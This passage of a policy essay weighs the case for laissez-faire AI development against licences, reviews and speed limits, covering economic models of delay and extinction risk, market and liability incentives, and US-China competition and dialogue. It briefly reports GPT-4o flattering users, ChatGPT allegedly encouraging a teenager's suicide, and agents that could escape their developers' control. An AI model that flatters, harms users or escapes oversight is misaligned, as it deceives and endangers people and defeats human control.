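An AI regulator would first have to decide what to measure. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, endorsed common safety standards on 30 November so that cautious companies would not be at a disadvantage. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that they proposed no way to enforce the standards. OpenAI suggested setting thresholds by how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist acknowledged that this measure is hard to compare between laboratories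 and misses some gains in reasoning. A regulator could start with simpler conditions, such as a minimum period of independent testing. Licence holders would still gain from being first, so they would have a reason to cut any safety work that the licence did not require.

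## The case for laissez-faire and the problem of foreign rivals

Defenders of laissez-faire expect licences, speed limits and shared prizes to do more harm by restraining competition between developers than the race itself would do. The investor Marc Andreessen made this case in two essays of 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World* he argued that companies should be free to build AI as fast as they can, and in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". The economist Tyler Cowen argued the same year that society should go ahead with AI even though nobody can foresee its effects, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, defends "permissionless innovation", under which people may try a new technology unless someone can show that it would do serious harm.

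The Trump administration puts more emphasis on China. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 described "a race to achieve global dominance", as Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*.

The case for laissez-faire rests on four claims: that delay means lost lives and income, that markets already reward safety, that regulators know too little to write good rules, and that a country that slows down loses to its rivals. Any of these could be true without the others.

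### What delay costs

About 60 million people die each year, many of them from diseases that better medicine could prevent. If AI will speed up medical research, slowing AI development means more deaths. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) weighs such health gains against the risk that AI causes human extinction.

In Jones's simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of extinction. He values a year of life at six times a year's average consumption, based on American estimates. Another year of AI therefore adds 10% of a year's consumption and carries an expected loss of 1% × 6 = 6%, so it is worth having. If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss is 12% and society should not use the AI at all.

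As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. With an annual risk of 1%, society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. If each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction (logarithmic utility), the value of a year of life is 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today's. This value reaches 10 when people are 55 times richer, which takes 40 years, by which time the chance of extinction has reached 33%. Jones also uses a common formula in which satisfaction approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. The value of a year of life is then 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is 4%.

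Longer lives change this result much more than higher incomes do. In a second version of the model, society decides once whether to adopt AI and faces the whole risk immediately. If satisfaction levels off as consumption rises, and AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Without longer lives, even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk to only 7.1%. Andreessen's argument is therefore much stronger as a case for medical advances than for higher incomes.

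Even so, the 29% applies to a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it. Advocates of pacing want to adopt it later, when it is safer. Jones notes that waiting for the risk to fall may be best, but he leaves that choice out of the model. Houlden's online extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option to pause, and in corrected code from 2025, some pause is optimal under certain inputs.

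If AI would halve the death rate, delaying it by a year would lead to about 40 million more deaths, or 0.5% of the population. Lowering the chance of extinction by half a percentage point would save the same number of people on average, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than that. Adding a one-year wait to Jones's formulas gives almost the same answer. If the risk is 10% today and satisfaction levels off, waiting is worthwhile when it brings the risk below about 9.5%.

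Some researchers expect delay to reduce the risk by much more than half a percentage point. In Gan's scenario, the first year of delay lowered the probability of catastrophe by 28 points, although his inputs were largely assumptions. But if the risk of extinction is only 0.3%, safety work cannot lower it by half a point, and Andreessen is right that a year's delay would cause more deaths than it prevented. The dispute is therefore about how dangerous AI is and how much researchers would learn in the extra time.

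Giving more weight to future generations does not greatly change how far a delay must lower the risk to be worthwhile. In one of Jones's examples, a society that barely discounts the future should accept a 91% risk of extinction to get infinite consumption and halve the death rate, because longer lives would enlarge every later generation. That figure again assumes a choice between now and never. If the same society can wait a year, waiting is still worthwhile when it lowers a 10% risk to about 9.5%.

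Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He points out that many people would consider extinction worse, which would strengthen the case for waiting. Waiting does less harm if doctors and researchers can keep using existing models while developers test the next ones, as they could under Amodei's plan.

### Whether markets already reward safety

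Customers can leave a developer whose models are unsafe, insurers can charge it more, and victims can sue. Anthropic adds the idea of a "race to the top", in which a developer attracts customers and staff by adopting a better safety practice, which pushes its rivals to copy it. Anthropic gives this as a reason to compete at the frontier, but it also supports legislation.

Safety policies offer some support for the idea. Anthropic published its first framework for severe risks in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Governments were asking for such policies at the time, so imitation was probably not the only cause. Companies can also copy one another's retreats, and by June 2026 all three had weakened or dropped promises to pause.

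Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI in both safety ratings and sales, so a reputation for safety does not have to ruin a company. But nobody knows how many customers chose Anthropic because of its safety work.

Customers are most effective at getting companies to fix faults that annoy them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model flattered users too much. No regulator had to intervene. But customers may also become attached to a model that is bad for them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new model that August, many users complained that they missed the old one's warmth, and the company restored it for paying customers.

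Courts can help people whom the market does not protect. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. A lawsuit needs a plaintiff who can show what caused the harm and a company that can pay for it, so lawsuits are much better suited to a single death than to a catastrophe.

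Liability can also discourage useful work. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a finding by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after companies faced the prospect of wider liability. Anyone who prefers courts to regulators because regulation slows innovation has to consider this effect too.

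An insurer that pays for accidents has good reason to demand tests. But to set a price, it needs some idea of how often accidents happen and how much they cost, and there is no record of AI catastrophes. Insurers had the same difficulty with nuclear power. In the 1950s they would not cover the full cost of a possible reactor accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability and promised government compensation. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from business policies, and an insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to monitor it. A law could require developers to buy insurance, but that would be an AI-specific obligation and no longer laissez-faire.

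The hospital and nuclear studies suggest that the market argument is sound for faults that drive away a developer's customers or reduce its sales. The argument is weak for attacks on third parties and for disasters too large for any company or insurer to pay for.

### Whether regulators should wait until they know more

A rule written early may address the wrong danger. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, contained no duties for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. Thresholds based on the computing power used in training may also become outdated, because developers have learned to improve models by letting them reason for longer when they answer.

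Uncertainty can also be a reason for caution. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which every sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident. Suppose they start with a 50% belief that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology would cause a disaster with a hazard rate of 20% a year. After five years without a disaster the belief falls to 27%, and after ten to 12%. In the model, society does best to adopt the technology gradually, beginning with the sectors where it could do least damage, and to speed up once a disaster looks unlikely.

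Acemoglu and Lensman find that a faster-growing technology often calls for slower adoption, because a more powerful technology does more damage when people misuse it. If society discounts future losses at 5% a year, an irreversible loss that starts at 1 a year and grows with the technology at 3% is equivalent to a loss of 50 today. If it grows at 4%, it is equivalent to 100. A short delay gives up only a small part of the long-run gains. In this model, the claim that AI will transform the economy strengthens the case for slower adoption, provided that the damage would exceed the benefits.

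Firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each sector separately. If that is impractical, a government could ban the technology only where it could do the most harm, until the risk has fallen.

Their model assumes that people learn about the technology as time passes, even if nobody uses it. Gans calls this "lab learning" and objects that some harms appear only in real use. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still change how millions of people behave. If society learns about such harms only by using AI, it will not discover them by delaying adoption.

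To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two equally important periods. There is a 25% chance that the AI is harmful, in which case full use also does damage of 4 per period. Full use in the first period reveals any harm, while use at half scale reveals it half the time. Society uses the AI fully in the second period unless it has found harm. If it has, it stops, or it is stuck with the first period's level of use if adoption is irreversible. The expected totals are:

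| First period | Society can stop using AI | Society cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Full use | 0.75 | 0 |
| Half-scale use | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| No use and no laboratory tests | 0 | 0 |
| No use, with tests that find half of all harmful AI | 0.38 | 0.38 |

If society can stop using the AI later, it should use it at once and watch what happens. If it can't, laboratory tests are the best choice, and when no tests are available, a limited trial is better than doing nothing. A delay is therefore worthwhile only if it produces knowledge, and it is most valuable when mistakes can't be undone.

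Gans is mainly concerned with harms like lost jobs and misinformation, and treats the catastrophic risks of AGI separately. Nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. But researchers need capable models to study catastrophic risks too, which is why Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little. This favours building a model and examining it under tight restrictions before releasing it to customers or using it to build its successor, rather than halting development early or releasing the model immediately.

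A regulator also doesn't have to understand a technology well to restrain it. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) considered a regulator that knows little about how developers will learn of harms and can't rely on their reports. They found that a fixed tax on risky research, together with a firm limit on the amount of experimentation, can give such a regulator the best guaranteed result. They compare this policy to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products on a limited scale under supervision. When regulators know little, there is good reason to prefer simple rules that an agency can revise over detailed ones that only a legislature can change.

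### Whether a country that slows down loses to China

At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He has also said that if America paused for safety, it might find itself "enslaved" to AI controlled by China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument in November 2026, when he called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*.

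In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects the three assumptions behind it: that a lead in AI will last, that safety rules slow a country down substantially, and that moving faster without them makes the country more secure.

On the first, he points out that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in the thirteen months to February 2025. These percentages compare ratings based on users' votes, and are hard to interpret because the zero point of such ratings is arbitrary. In direct comparisons, the best American model's share of votes against the best Chinese one fell from roughly 64% to about 53%. The gap has since widened. In the mid-November 2026 ranking, also based on users' votes, the best Chinese model was twentieth, though that rank may exaggerate the distance because one American company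 can fill several places with versions of the same model. The lag in time is a more useful measure, and Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

Arbel and Tokson explain why leads in AI tend to be short. OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Rivals can also train their models on the answers of better ones. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An American company's advances therefore help its Chinese competitors advance too.

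For the same reason, Arbel and Tokson reject the comparison with the race to the Moon. That race ended when somebody landed there, but military and economic competition in AI has no set end point. The leader could make its position permanent only by conquering or disabling its rival, and a rival that feared this might attack first, perhaps with nuclear weapons.

Recursive self-improvement is the most serious exception. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead when AI makes their research three times as fast. They will do 21 months' worth of work in the seven months before Chinese developers reach the same point and speed up as well. The lead is still seven months, but the difference in ability is three times as large and could matter a great deal in a conflict. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, and shortages of hardware and electricity, to limit this effect. They may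 be right, but they wrote in May 2026, before Amodei reported that AI had drastically accelerated progress over the summer. If he is right, a lead is worth more than their argument suggests, and an uncontrolled race is more dangerous.

How much a safety rule reduces a lead depends on its design. Suppose each American model has to pass a 30-day review before release, while its developer starts work on the next one. The review delays every release by 30 days, so a seven-month lead shrinks to six months and stays there. Amodei's 60-day wait before a new model can help build its successor keeps shrinking the lead with each new model. In the earlier example, the wait lengthened the time to the next model from 60 days to 90, which cuts the developer's speed by a third. A Chinese competitor that kept its own pace would then close a seven-month lead in 21 months. Catching up would take longer if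 the competitor depended on copying American models.

Abiri argues that good regulation can even help an industry, for instance by making the law more predictable. Much of the research he cites is about environmental rules, which generally had little effect on competitiveness. This evidence is relevant to audits and reporting, but less so to a speed limit, which has to slow developers noticeably to work.

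Speed also has an uncertain effect on security. A careless American developer could let its agents escape or let a foreign government steal its model. Requiring companies to protect their models would help preserve the American lead. China also regulates AI. Since 2023 it has required many public chatbots to pass a government security assessment, though much of the assessment concerns political content.

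### Talks between the United States and China

A limit that bound both the United States and China would remove the fear of falling behind, at least for those two countries. In late September 2026, their governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Both said its purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

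Bessent was more specific about the aims in November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). If an escaped American AI agent damaged a Chinese power company, for example, a warning could keep China from mistaking the damage for a deliberate attack.

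After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. None of the written statements released after the talks mentioned the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither side has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. China's official news agency reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

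Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of military action but is less formal. It concerns the use of AI in war, so it would not slow the training of a dangerous model.

By early December, the dialogue had produced little that would affect competition between developers. Both governments had promised another exchange in November, but neither appears to have announced a session separate from the leaders' meeting. Bessent still insisted that America "must stay ahead" and, according to Rediff, said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Trump said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reported.

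### Which rules the arguments count against

The four arguments have different implications for particular policies:

| Argument | Disclosure and audits | Short review before release | Speed limit in one country | Same speed limit in the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay costs lives and income | Hardly | Slightly | Yes, unless safety improves enough | Yes, unless safety improves enough |
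| Markets reward safety | Only for faults that buyers notice | Only for faults that buyers notice | Only for faults that buyers notice | Only for faults that buyers notice |
| Regulators know too little | No, since both provide information | If nobody has good tests | If the limit is hard to revise | If the limit is hard to revise |
| A slower country loses to China | Hardly | Slightly | Yes | No, if each can check the other |

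The market argument is the only one that would make every AI-specific rule unnecessary, and it would do so only if it held for catastrophes as well as ordinary faults. Andreessen reaches a more sweeping conclusion partly because he distrusts the people who would shape the rules and expects large companies to use the rules against start-ups.

The China argument also supports some regulation. A government that believes a lead over China is vital should want its developers to guard their models against theft, and to know when one of them loses control of its agents. It should also be willing to accept a joint limit if it could confirm that China was obeying it. Inspectors would have to check Chinese and American data centres, and neither government has publicly agreed to let them in.
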